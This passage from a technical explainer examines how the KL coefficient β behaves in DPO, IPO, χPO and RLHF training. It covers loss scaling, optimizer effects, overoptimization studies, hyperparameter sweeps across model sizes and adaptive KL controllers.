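The loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product. A margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy favours the chosen response by twice as many nats. When β is small, even a large margin reduces the loss only slightly. At β = 0.001, a margin of 100 nats lowers the loss from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.644.

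Validation loss can mislead someone who tunes the learning rate along with β, because runs with similar losses can end up at different distances from the reference model. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback twice, first with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, then with β = 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005. After six epochs (passes over the data), the validation losses were 0.5210 and 0.5219, but the KL per token was 0.81 in the first run and 0.28 in the second.

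The losses converge because both runs have the same product of learning rate and β. In the stall model, this makes them stop at the same value of βΔ, and so at the same loss, but the run with the smaller β has twice the margin Δ when it stops. However, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, matched runs had visibly different training losses throughout.

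On AlpacaEval 2, with Qwen2.5-14B as the judge and a correction for length, the UltraFeedback policy that stayed closer to the reference model won 62 percent of comparisons and the other won 49 percent. Validation loss would not have shown which was better. Such runs can be distinguished by their average margin and their KL on fresh responses, both of which are easy to log.

### The centered-softplus loss

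Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract the starting value of the loss and divide by β:

$$\mathcal L_{\rm norm} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2} = \frac{\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}-\log 2}{\beta}.$$

Neither operation changes which policy minimizes the loss. The gradient becomes −σ(−βΔ), whose magnitude starts at one half for any β. β now sets only how quickly the gradient shrinks as the margin grows, and the learning rate sets the step size. If training stops when the gradient's magnitude falls below a fixed threshold, the stall margin is a constant divided by β, with no dead zone and no peak.

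As β approaches zero, the loss approaches −Δ/2, which decreases without limit as the margin Δ grows. Kruzhilov treats this as a limiting case rather than a recommended setting, and found it less stable than any positive β.

With the new loss, a sweep over β is no longer also a sweep over step size, but the loss isn't expected to produce better models. Under SGD, it is exactly ordinary DPO with a different learning rate, so anyone who retunes the learning rate for each β can get the same result. On HelpSteer3, eight pairs of runs with matched learning rates showed no significant difference on AlpacaEval 2 or on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions.

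Values of this loss are also easier to compare across β, though only while βΔ is small. At a margin Δ of 50 nats, the loss is −21.9 for β = 0.01 and −19.0 for β = 0.02. At 500 nats, the values are much further apart, at −68.6 and −34.7, because each curve flattens out at −log 2/β.

### AdamW hides most of this

Most projects train with AdamW, which divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. A factor of β in the gradient appears in both and cancels. The cancellation fails only because AdamW adds a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to the denominator. With β taken out of the gradient averages m and v, the step is

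$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\varepsilon/\beta},$$

where η is the learning rate. The coefficient matters once ε/β is no longer tiny beside √v.

Kruzhilov used training logs to estimate the β at which this term halves the step at the start of training. This threshold was about 0.0000007 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 0.00001 for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on HH-RLHF. Both thresholds fell as training went on. Common DPO coefficients, from 0.01 to 0.2, are at least roughly a thousand times larger. In his AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, policies with β of 0.000001 or less barely moved, while those with β = 0.001 trained normally.

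The dead zone therefore gives someone using AdamW at β = 0.1 no reason to doubt that a smaller β moves the model further. Even under SGD, common values of β are above the peak, where lowering β still increases the distance. The problem with comparing losses remains, because it comes from the loss itself, not the optimizer.

### Responses that the dataset leaves out

The other weakness, which a better optimizer would not fix, is that the margin only compares two responses and does not limit what happens to the rest. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains only the first two.

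| Response | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| chosen | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| rejected | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| not in the dataset | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Both policies make the chosen response four times as likely as the rejected one, so both have a margin of log 4, or 1.39 nats, and their DPO losses are equal at any given β. But policy A is 0.15 nats from the reference model, while policy B is 1.35 nats away and gives very little probability to either response the annotator saw. In practice, training starts at the reference model and may never reach policy B, but if it doesn't, that is because of the network and the optimizer rather than the loss.

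The derivation of DPO shows that it has the same optimum as the KL-penalized objective if the preference data cover everything the reference model might write and include enough labels to show how often people prefer each response. Real datasets don't meet either condition.

### When every preference looks certain

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if people always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can match those preferences only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the KL coefficient. If people prefer the winning response with probability p, the best-fitting margin is log(p/(1 − p))/β, which grows without limit as p approaches 1 for any value of β.

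Few real preferences are that certain, but a dataset makes them look that way. If 80 percent of people prefer a response and three of them vote, all three agree about half the time. Most preference pairs have a single label, which is unanimous by definition. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the margin keeps growing until training stops. That is why a stopping threshold could matter so much in Kruzhilov's account. In practice, the pairs share one network, and conflicting labels on similar pairs also limit the margins.

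RLHF can be trained on the same labels, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it is less affected because its reward model underfits. Developers regularize reward models, which keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty can still offset them. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, though stopping training early can replace some of it.

The proposed remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), starts from a more general objective. This objective rewards a response by a function Ψ(q), where q is the probability that the response is preferred, and subtracts the usual KL penalty. RLHF and DPO correspond to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), which makes going from 99 to 99.9 percent worth about as much as going from 50 to 91 percent. IPO uses the probability itself, Ψ(q) = q. The reward is then a win rate between 0 and 1, so the margin between any two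 responses is at most 1/β at the optimum.

For a recorded pair, the IPO loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\rm IPO} = \Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

At β = 0.1 the target margin is 5 nats, and the loss pushes the margin back down if it goes higher. If 75 percent of labels on the same pair favour one response, the best margin is 2.5 nats, compared with 11 nats for DPO. With this loss, β limits the margin even when the labels are unanimous.

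### Objections to IPO

IPO limits the margin, but this does not limit the distance from the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not the probability of either, so there are too few constraints, the optimum is not unique, and the KL regularization fails as well. Policies A and B above have the same IPO loss, as well as the same DPO loss.

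The objection seems right for finite datasets of long text, where the comparisons never cover every response the reference model can produce. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique, but their theorem assumes full coverage, so it doesn't contradict the objection.

IPO's optimum also depends on which responses the candidates are compared against, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses. Take two responses with Bradley–Terry rewards of 4 and 2. Against weak competitors with reward 0, they win 98 and 88 percent of the time, a gap of 10 points. Against competitors with reward 3, they win 73 and 27 percent of the time, a gap of 46 points. At β = 0.1, IPO's ideal margin between the two responses is 1 nat with the weak competitors and 4.6 nats with the stronger ones. DPO's is 20 nats in both cases. Two projects that run IPO with the same β on the same kind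 of prompts can therefore have quite different optimal policies.

IPO doesn't separate β from the step size either. Kruzhilov points out that its gradient at the start of training is −1/β, so β affects the step size in the opposite direction from DPO. Under SGD, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first steps ten times larger.

### Is KL the wrong measure for a fixed dataset?

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that even a correctly enforced KL penalty is too weak when all the preference data come from the reference model and nobody can collect more.

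The reward implied by such data is accurate on responses that the reference model often writes. Its accuracy under a new policy depends on the average of π/π_ref under that policy, called coverage. Extreme ratios raise this average and its logarithm, the order-2 Rényi divergence, much more than they raise KL. If a policy writes a response 1 percent of the time and the reference model writes it once in a million times, the KL can still be only about 0.08 nats, even though the dataset almost certainly contains no judgement of that response.

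Apart from constants, the average ratio is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, and Huang and colleagues penalize both this and the KL. Repeating the DPO derivation with the combined penalty replaces log z in the loss with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref. The resulting method, χPO, also clips extreme values. A response that becomes 100 times as likely counts as 4.6 in DPO and as 104.6 in χPO, so the χPO loss levels off long before the ratio gets that high. With a reward range of 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty allows ratios of up to about e^(1/β), or 22,000, while the combined penalty allows roughly 1 + 1/β, or 11.

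The extra term also breaks the tie between policies A and B. Their margins under χPO are 2.59 and 1.46, so policy A, which keeps the responses that annotators saw, has the lower loss.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example that has four possible responses and 1,000 comparisons. A safe response has a reference probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1 in 2,000; one has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner does not know which. The remaining response has a reward of 0. There is about one chance in seven that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the learner cannot tell which of them is good. Suppose the learner guesses wrong. The optimal policies under that mistaken reward are as follows.

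| β | DPO: safe response | DPO: bad rare response | χPO: safe response | χPO: bad rare response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91% | 1% | 79% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 96% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 98% | 2.4% |

At β = 0.05, DPO makes every response in the dataset, including the best one, less likely than it was under the reference model, and puts almost all the probability on a response that no annotator saw. A larger β avoids this but leaves more probability on the worthless fourth response.

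DPO can still do nearly as well on this example as always giving the safe response, if β is chosen well. Near β = 0.145, its average reward is 0.47, against 0.50 for the safe response. The formal claim is that, with the best β for each method, this shortfall shrinks exponentially more slowly for DPO than for χPO as the dataset grows. A more elaborate construction extends the lower bound on DPO's error to all values of β. A popular fix, adding an ordinary supervised loss to DPO, fails on the original example.

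### How much χPO helps

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using GPT-4o to compare the results with a baseline.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the noise. χPO does better when training runs too long, and much better when β is too small. Part of this advantage probably comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO adds a term to the KL penalty at the same β, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference model. A comparison at equal achieved KL would show whether the χ² term also moves the policy in a better direction.

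Huang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and their theory has limits too. They know of no way to pick the ideal coefficient from the data, because it depends on the policies' coverage and true reward, which nobody can measure. Their error bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, R, by a factor of e^(2R), which is about 7 when R is 1 and 22,000 when R is 5. They trace this factor to the Bradley–Terry model and find it in all earlier guarantees of this kind. They also prove that no method can offer the same guarantee from a fixed dataset if preferences do not follow that model, for instance because people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

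## How much do DPO results change with beta?

Changing β can have almost no effect on DPO results, or it can make the model collapse. In open-ended writing, lowering β usually improves results up to a point and then makes them worse, sometimes abruptly. In one simple classification task, a fivefold change in β made no visible difference. The learning rate can matter as much as β.

### Win rate rises and falls with KL

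In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether methods without a separate reward model also overoptimize. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, which replaces DPO's loss with a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βΔ). For each method, they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β. Each run made one pass over 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries at a learning rate of 0.0000005. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries written by people.

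With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL up to a point and then fell. A smaller β gave a higher KL, which fits the usual reading of β. The optimizer was RMSProp, which rescales gradients much as AdamW does, so a small β probably didn't shrink the training steps much.

Loosely constrained runs tended to do best after only a quarter of the data, and their win rates then declined while KL kept growing. A full pass takes about 720 updates, so the best checkpoint came at about update 180, only about 30 updates after the learning rate reached its full value. A developer who evaluates only the final model of such a run might blame β for the bad result, even though stopping earlier would have avoided much of the decline.

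With 256 posts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so the position of any one peak is uncertain. The pattern is more reliable because it recurs across methods and model sizes. It also appeared with DPO and SLiC on Gemma 2 2B with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

Small models overoptimized sooner. At the same settings, the 1B model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones, and its performance improved little and began to decline almost at once. The 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

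IPO also reached a lower KL than DPO and SLiC at the same β. The paper writes the IPO loss as (βΔ − 1)², which has a target margin of 1/β, twice the target in IPO's original form. SLiC also stops increasing the margin at 1/β, yet it overoptimized about as much as DPO. A plausible reason is that SLiC's hinge loss is flat beyond 1/β, so if updates for other pairs move a margin past the target, SLiC doesn't reduce it, while IPO does.

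### Which curve fits?

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their win rates with the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, d·(a − b·log d) with d = √KL. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The DPO results therefore support plotting quality against √KL, but they don't show which of the two formulas is better.

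The choice between the two formulas matters for extrapolation. The quadratic predicts that the whole gain is gone at 4 times the KL of the peak, while the logarithmic formula predicts this at 7.4 times. Neither can hold at arbitrarily high KL, since both eventually predict a negative win rate.

### Signs of trouble that aren't

Within each model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the trained model ranked correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate. Developers commonly watch both statistics during DPO training, but they were poor guides to quality.

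The probability of the chosen responses often falls during DPO, even though the loss is supposed to favour them. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the size of this fall and found the same hump-shaped curve. Summaries were better with some decline and worse only when the decline was large. A falling probability alone is therefore not a reason to raise β.

Length explains only part of the overoptimization. Adding a length correction to DPO changed the trade-off between KL and win rate for the 2.8B model, but win rate still declined. Response length explained more of the variation in log π_θ/π_ref for the 1B model, and more under a tight KL constraint than under a loose one. The team suggests that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference model, relies more on simple features such as length.

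They also trained a small recurrent network on an artificial task with a single preference pair, where they could track the probability of every possible sequence. At β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that appeared nowhere in the data. A single pair is an extreme case, but the result shows that this shift, which the loss permits in theory, can also happen in training.

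### A cliff below the best value

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied β while training two 7B chat models on UltraFeedback for three epochs. Both models had already been through supervised fine-tuning; one was based on Mistral and the other was Tulu 2. They measured length-corrected win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.

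| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

The best values of β were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 that the projects behind both models had used. But halving the best β for Mistral lowered its score by almost 4 points, and halving it for Tulu left the model worse than before DPO. Halving it again broke the Tulu model completely.

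The evidence that DPO fails at very low β is stronger than the evidence for any exact best value. The benchmark has 804 prompts. If each comparison counted as a simple win or loss, a score of 16 would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so Mistral's difference between β = 0.01 and 0.02 is within the noise, as is Tulu's gain from lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02. A 1.5B model scored between 4.75 and 5.89 at every β from 0.1 down to 0.005, compared with 4.82 before DPO, but produced degenerate output at 0.001.

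The low optimum also warrants caution because GPT-4 both scored the training data and judged the test. The same overlap favoured small coefficients in Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs.

The effect of β was large enough to reverse a comparison between methods. ORPO, which needs no reference model, scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. This is higher than the 13.42 of Zephyr, an earlier DPO model trained from the same Mistral checkpoint with β = 0.1, but lower than the 16.25 that Liu and colleagues got with β = 0.01. When a paper reports that a new method beats DPO, it is worth checking whether anyone tuned DPO's β.

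### A weak constraint changes a few tokens drastically

To see what goes wrong at small β, Liu and colleagues compared each token's log-probability under the trained and reference models. Most log-probabilities changed moderately, but a small share changed enormously, and that share grew as β fell. The researchers illustrate the scale with a difference of −10, which makes a token about 22,000 times less likely.

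The end-of-response token lost the most probability among tokens that appeared at least 100 times. It lost more at smaller β, and the models wrote longer answers. At β = 0.01, Mistral's average response grew from 205 to 359 tokens.

A policy can become much less likely to stop early while adding little KL. Suppose the reference model would stop with probability 5 percent at each of 20 points in an answer. A policy that never stops at those points adds −log 0.95, or about 0.05 nats, at each one, which is about 1 nat in total. The reference model would have stopped by the last of them 64 percent of the time. DPO doesn't enforce a KL penalty on whole responses, but even a properly enforced one would allow a large change in when the model stops.

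This finding is compatible with the result that length explains less of the variation under a loose constraint, though the two seem to conflict. A weakly constrained model can write longer answers while also changing in many ways unrelated to length, which reduces the share of the variation between responses that length explains.

A smaller β helped the models rank responses. Before DPO, the Mistral model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in only 43.5 percent of validation pairs. After training, it did so in 49.5 percent of pairs at β = 0.1, 60.5 percent at 0.01 and 70.4 percent at 0.005. But ranking accuracy can keep improving long after the quality of the generated text has become poor. At β = 0.005, the Tulu model ranked 68 percent of pairs correctly but produced degenerate text.

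### The best β depends on the reference model

Liu and colleagues also tried stronger reference models in place of the usual copy of the starting model. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, their Mistral model scored 20.25 at β = 1, 100 times the β that worked best with the usual reference. Scores stayed above 18 from β = 0.1 to β = 10.

If the reference differs from the starting policy, β has a different effect, because the preference margin no longer starts at zero. At β = 10, a margin of half a nat reduces the loss to 0.007, so training does little more than bring the policy's preference between two responses into line with the reference's. With a stronger reference, a large β therefore pulls the policy towards a better model instead of holding it near its starting point. The best score, 20.25, was close to the stronger reference's 20.55.

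A stronger reference model did not always improve results. Llama 3 70B scored 34.40 by itself, but when it was the reference for the Mistral model, the best score was 15.37, slightly lower than with a copy of the Mistral model as the reference. For Tulu 2, which derives from Llama 2, the Llama 3 reference gave 11.17 at β = 1, while the Mistral reference produced degenerate output at every β of 0.1 or less. The team suspects that the two models need a similar architecture or similar pretraining data. This is a reasonable guess, but two starting models and two stronger references are too few to establish it.

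### A joint grid over β and the learning rate

None of these experiments varied the learning rate together with β. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, using five Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model for one pass over about 259,000 preference pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO. They tried the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04) on every model, then added more where a model seemed to need them, for a total of 10 to 18 per model.

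The team tested the models on four chat benchmarks, where another language model grades the answers, and seven static benchmarks with fixed answers or rules, such as school mathematics and commonsense questions. One of the chat scores is an Elo rating, in which a lead of D points corresponds to a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

At 4B, the best and worst settings in a four-by-four part of the grid were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win roughly 84.5 percent of comparisons. DPO improved on the starting checkpoint by 176 points, a win probability of 73.3 percent. By these figures, the worst setting was about 119 points below the starting checkpoint, so a poor choice can leave the model worse than it was before DPO.

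The best setting also depended on the benchmark. For the 8B model, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the chat benchmarks taken together and 4 × 10⁻⁶ on the static ones, both with β = 0.01. The ranking of settings was mostly similar across the four chat benchmarks but often differed across the static ones, which is unsurprising because those test such different skills.

### How much of the spread comes from β?

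The 295-point gap between the best and worst scores reflects both β and the learning rate, and their effects can't be separated from those two scores alone. But the paper also reports how the best setting for one model or dataset performs on another. Some of these settings differ only in β or only in the learning rate, so comparing them allows a rough separation of the two effects.

Mahadik and colleagues score each setting by its regret, which is 0 for the best of the settings compared and 1 for the worst. The table shows their figures for Dolci-Instruct-DPO, with all eleven benchmarks combined.

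| Model | Learning rate | β | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0 |
| 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0 |
| 8B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 | 1.00 |

At 4B, the learning rate caused nearly all of the drop in performance. Doubling it from its best value at the same β took the model from the best of nine settings to nearly the worst, and then quadrupling β recovered very little. At 8B, quadrupling the learning rate lowered performance by 29 percent of the range between the best and worst settings, and then quadrupling β lowered it by the other 71 percent. At 1.7B, quadrupling β lowered performance by only 11 percent of the range.

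The 8B result is odd, because a larger β should restrain a model that takes large steps. Each setting had a single training run, so an unlucky run could explain this jump or the one at 4B. Regret also doesn't show the size of the range, which may be much narrower for one model than for another. The table is good evidence that neither value can be ignored, but weak evidence about which matters more in general.

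AdamW makes different values of β easier to compare, because the learning rate sets the step size and β mainly determines how soon each preference pair stops contributing much to the gradient.

The lowest β in the grid scored best at every model size when the team combined all eleven benchmarks, so the best value could be lower still. It could perhaps be close to a sharp drop in performance like the one for Mistral and Tulu at 0.005 or 0.01. Those two models had different training data, so any such drop for Qwen3 could come at a different β.

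### Settings that don't transfer

A setting chosen on a smaller model to save money may not suit a larger one. On the chat benchmarks, the nine shared settings ranked similarly for the 0.6B and 1.7B models, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order). The rankings were also broadly similar among the three larger models. But every correlation between one of the two smaller models and one of the three larger ones was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72.

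Similarity in size did not predict whether one model's best setting would work well for another. The 1.7B model's best setting was close to the worst for the 4B model, while the 0.6B model's best setting had a regret of only 0.29 at 8B. Comparisons with Llama models of similar size gave one positive correlation and two negative ones. The smallest model may also be a bad stand-in because the two language models that judged the chat answers disagreed about how to rank its settings, though they agreed closely for all the other models.

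The best setting also depended on the preference data. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine settings on UltraFeedback, the best one stayed the same for the 0.6B model. For the four larger models, it moved to β = 0.04 and a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶, the highest values in the grid. At 8B and 14B, the best setting for each dataset was the worst for the other.

Some of that reversal may come from the number of updates rather than the content of the data. A pass over UltraFeedback takes about 469 updates, compared with 2,031 for Dolci-Instruct-DPO, and a run with fewer updates needs larger steps to change the model as much. For the 8B model, the best learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is 0.0019 on UltraFeedback and 0.0020 on Dolci. This doesn't explain why the best β rose as well, and the best learning rate on UltraFeedback could lie above the range tested. A run on a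 Dolci subset the size of UltraFeedback would separate the effect of the number of updates from that of the content.

### Choosing from the loss or from a short run

Validation loss was a bad way to choose a setting. The setting with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.53 across the five models, about what a random pick would give if the scores were evenly spread. For the 0.6B model, the setting with the lowest loss did worst on the chat benchmarks.

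Because losses at different β aren't directly comparable, Mahadik and colleagues also ranked the learning rates by loss separately within each β. The loss was unreliable even at a fixed β, with a correlation with benchmark results that ranged from −0.67 for the smallest model to 0.67 for the largest. Ranking accuracy on the training pairs worked well for the two smallest models but failed for the rest, much as it did in the Reddit experiments.

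The loss has some predictive value. In preliminary runs that searched β up to 1, lower loss had an average correlation of 0.67 with better static scores, but only 0.16 with better chat scores. The loss may help rule out very poor settings across a wide range without helping to choose among reasonable ones.

Short runs predicted the final ranking of settings better. After 600 updates, about 30 percent of training, the ranking on all eleven benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. For the 4B model, the best setting at that point was also the best at the end. The learning rate schedule probably helps. The rate rises briefly and then declines to zero, so by update 600 a run has applied about 45 percent of its total learning rate, summed over all updates.

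Rankings can still change during training. On UltraFeedback, the 1.7B model's correlation on chat benchmarks dropped to 0.08 at update 96 and was back at 0.72 by update 144. A setting that overoptimizes may also look best early because it changes the model faster, as happened in the loosely constrained Reddit runs. It is safer to use short runs to discard the weakest settings and then train several of the others to the end.

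### Tasks where β hardly matters

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The correct label was the chosen response and the wrong label was the rejected one. Accuracy was 89.72 percent at β = 0.1, 89.75 percent at 0.2 and 89.69 percent at 0.5. The difference between the best and worst results is about 24 of the 40,430 question pairs in the development set.

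This says little about the strength of a KL penalty, because the loss in the paper has no reference model. It is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log P_\theta(y_l\mid x)]\big).$$

With only two labels, the expression in square brackets is the model's log-odds for the correct label. At β = 1, the loss is exactly the cross-entropy of ordinary supervised training. Any other β rescales the log-odds, but the network can compensate by making them larger or smaller. Accuracy depends only on their sign, so a large effect of β would have been surprising. The same algebra explains why training from scratch with this loss did nearly as well as supervised training (89.46 against 89.87 percent).

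A low β should also do less harm in models that only judge responses. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used DPO to train models that compare answers to legal questions. The test is whether the trained model gives the better answer a higher probability. A model could pass it and still write badly, like the degenerate Tulu model, and bad writing is the main symptom of a β that is too small.

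Moderate effects of β would also be hard to detect. Their best model, based on Ministral 8B, ranked 72.7 percent of pairs correctly on a general test, but with 373 pairs the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way. How the training pairs were written had a much larger effect. Training on the original legal pairs raised accuracy on the legal benchmark from 59.3 to 61.9 percent, while training on versions rewritten to balance the lengths of good and bad answers raised it to 81.8 percent. In a project like this, checking the pairs for shortcuts such as length differences is probably a better use of time than a fine sweep over β.

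### Why the studies disagree

The best β can differ even on the same dataset. On UltraFeedback, Liu and colleagues found the best results at 0.01 and 0.02, while four of the five Qwen3 models did best at 0.04, the highest value tested. Liu and colleagues judged only chat quality and trained for about 6,000 small-batch updates. The Qwen3 models were evaluated on a combination of chat and static benchmarks and trained for 469 updates with batches four times as large. The base models also differed, so the gap in the best β may have more than one cause.

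The effect of β also depends on the length of the run, because under AdamW or RMSProp a larger β slows training only once βΔ is well above zero. A short run at a low learning rate may end before then, in which case results will change little across a sweep over β. In a longer run, models trained with small β can go past their peak, which makes results vary much more across the same sweep.

The way a study chooses checkpoints can also shrink or exaggerate the differences between beta values. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated several checkpoints in each run, so they could see models trained with a small beta peak and then get worse. A sweep that reports only final checkpoints makes small betas look worse than they would at their best checkpoints. Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints by validation loss, which might have avoided overtraining in some runs, but the Qwen3 results suggest that validation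 loss is an unreliable way to find the best checkpoint.

Finally, a sweep can miss a sharp drop in scores that lies outside its range. If the Mistral sweep had stopped at 0.01, scores would have ranged from 13 to 16, and smaller values of β would have looked slightly better. The Qwen3 sweep did stop there. Extending it to 0.005 and 0.0025 at two or three learning rates, with repeated seeds for the best few settings, would show whether those models were near an optimum or near such a drop.

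## Can the coefficient adjust itself during reinforcement learning?

A simple feedback rule can change β during a run to hold the policy near a chosen KL divergence. This removes the need to guess β, but someone still has to decide how far the policy should move, and the rule can react too slowly. In summarization experiments, updating the reference model during training worked better than a fixed or shrinking β.

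### Steering towards a target KL

Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes reached quite different KL divergences. This made the models hard to compare, because one with a higher reward might simply have moved further from the reference model. In theory, β and the reward determine the optimal policy and therefore its KL. KL can still vary between seeds because runs stop short of the optimum, or because reward models trained with different seeds give different scores. If rewards are normally distributed, a reward model whose scores have a 20 percent larger standard deviation leads to 44 percent more KL at the same β.

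For some experiments they therefore let β vary. After each update, the program compares the measured KL with a target:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\rm target}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\rm target}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

The clip keeps the relative error e between −0.2 and 0.2, so a gain of 0.1 limits each change in β to 2 percent. With a target of 8 nats, the controller behaves as follows.

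| Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | After clipping | Change in β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.2 | −2% |
| 7 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −1.25% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 9 | 0.125 | 0.125 | +1.25% |
| 16 | 1 | 0.2 | +2% |
| 80 | 9 | 0.2 | +2% |

At 2 percent per update, β needs 35 updates to double and 116 to grow tenfold. The style experiments used 2 million responses in batches of 1,024, so if the program changes β once per batch, β can double in less than 2 percent of training. But the controller changes β no faster at a KL of 80 nats than at 16.

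Ziegler and colleagues used a KL target of 8 nats to compare sources of reward for their sentiment task. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so the target was a third of a nat per token. Some runs trained directly on the true reward and others on reward models learned from a limited number of simulated human choices, with five seeds for each. Reward models trained on 20,000 to 60,000 choices did nearly as well as the true reward. Because the runs had the same target, differences in KL divergence are unlikely to explain differences in score.

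### A target in place of a coefficient

β stops changing only when the KL equals the target, so its starting value matters much less than the target does. One advantage is that the target does not depend on the scale of the reward. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimal policy reaches the target when β = s/√(2·KL_target). For 8 nats, that is 0.25 when s = 1 and 0.5 when s = 2. Someone who doubles every reward has to double a fixed β by hand, while the controller does it automatically.

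A rough guess at the target KL is also safer than a rough guess at β. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, missing the best KL by a factor of two in either direction loses less than a tenth of the possible gain. KL grows with 1/β², so a twofold error in KL corresponds to an error of only about 40 percent in β.

The target still depends on the task. A total KL divergence of 8 nats allows large changes to a 24-token continuation but only small changes per token, on average, to a 1,000-token answer. A better reward model can justify a higher target for the same reasons it allows a smaller coefficient.

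A KL target can be higher than the policy would reach even without a penalty. In the earlier example with three responses, a policy that always gives the best response is only 3 nats from the reference model, so if the target were 8 nats, the controller would keep lowering β towards zero. The same can happen when the reward comes from checking answers, because once the policy solves every problem, further changes can't raise the reward. In a real network, random drift could then raise the KL with almost no penalty to limit it. A β that keeps falling while the reward stays flat is a sign that the target is too high.

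### β as a Lagrange multiplier

The controller is closely related to a standard method for optimization under a constraint. Suppose the aim is to maximize the average reward while keeping the KL at or below a limit κ. The method combines both in one expression, the Lagrangian:

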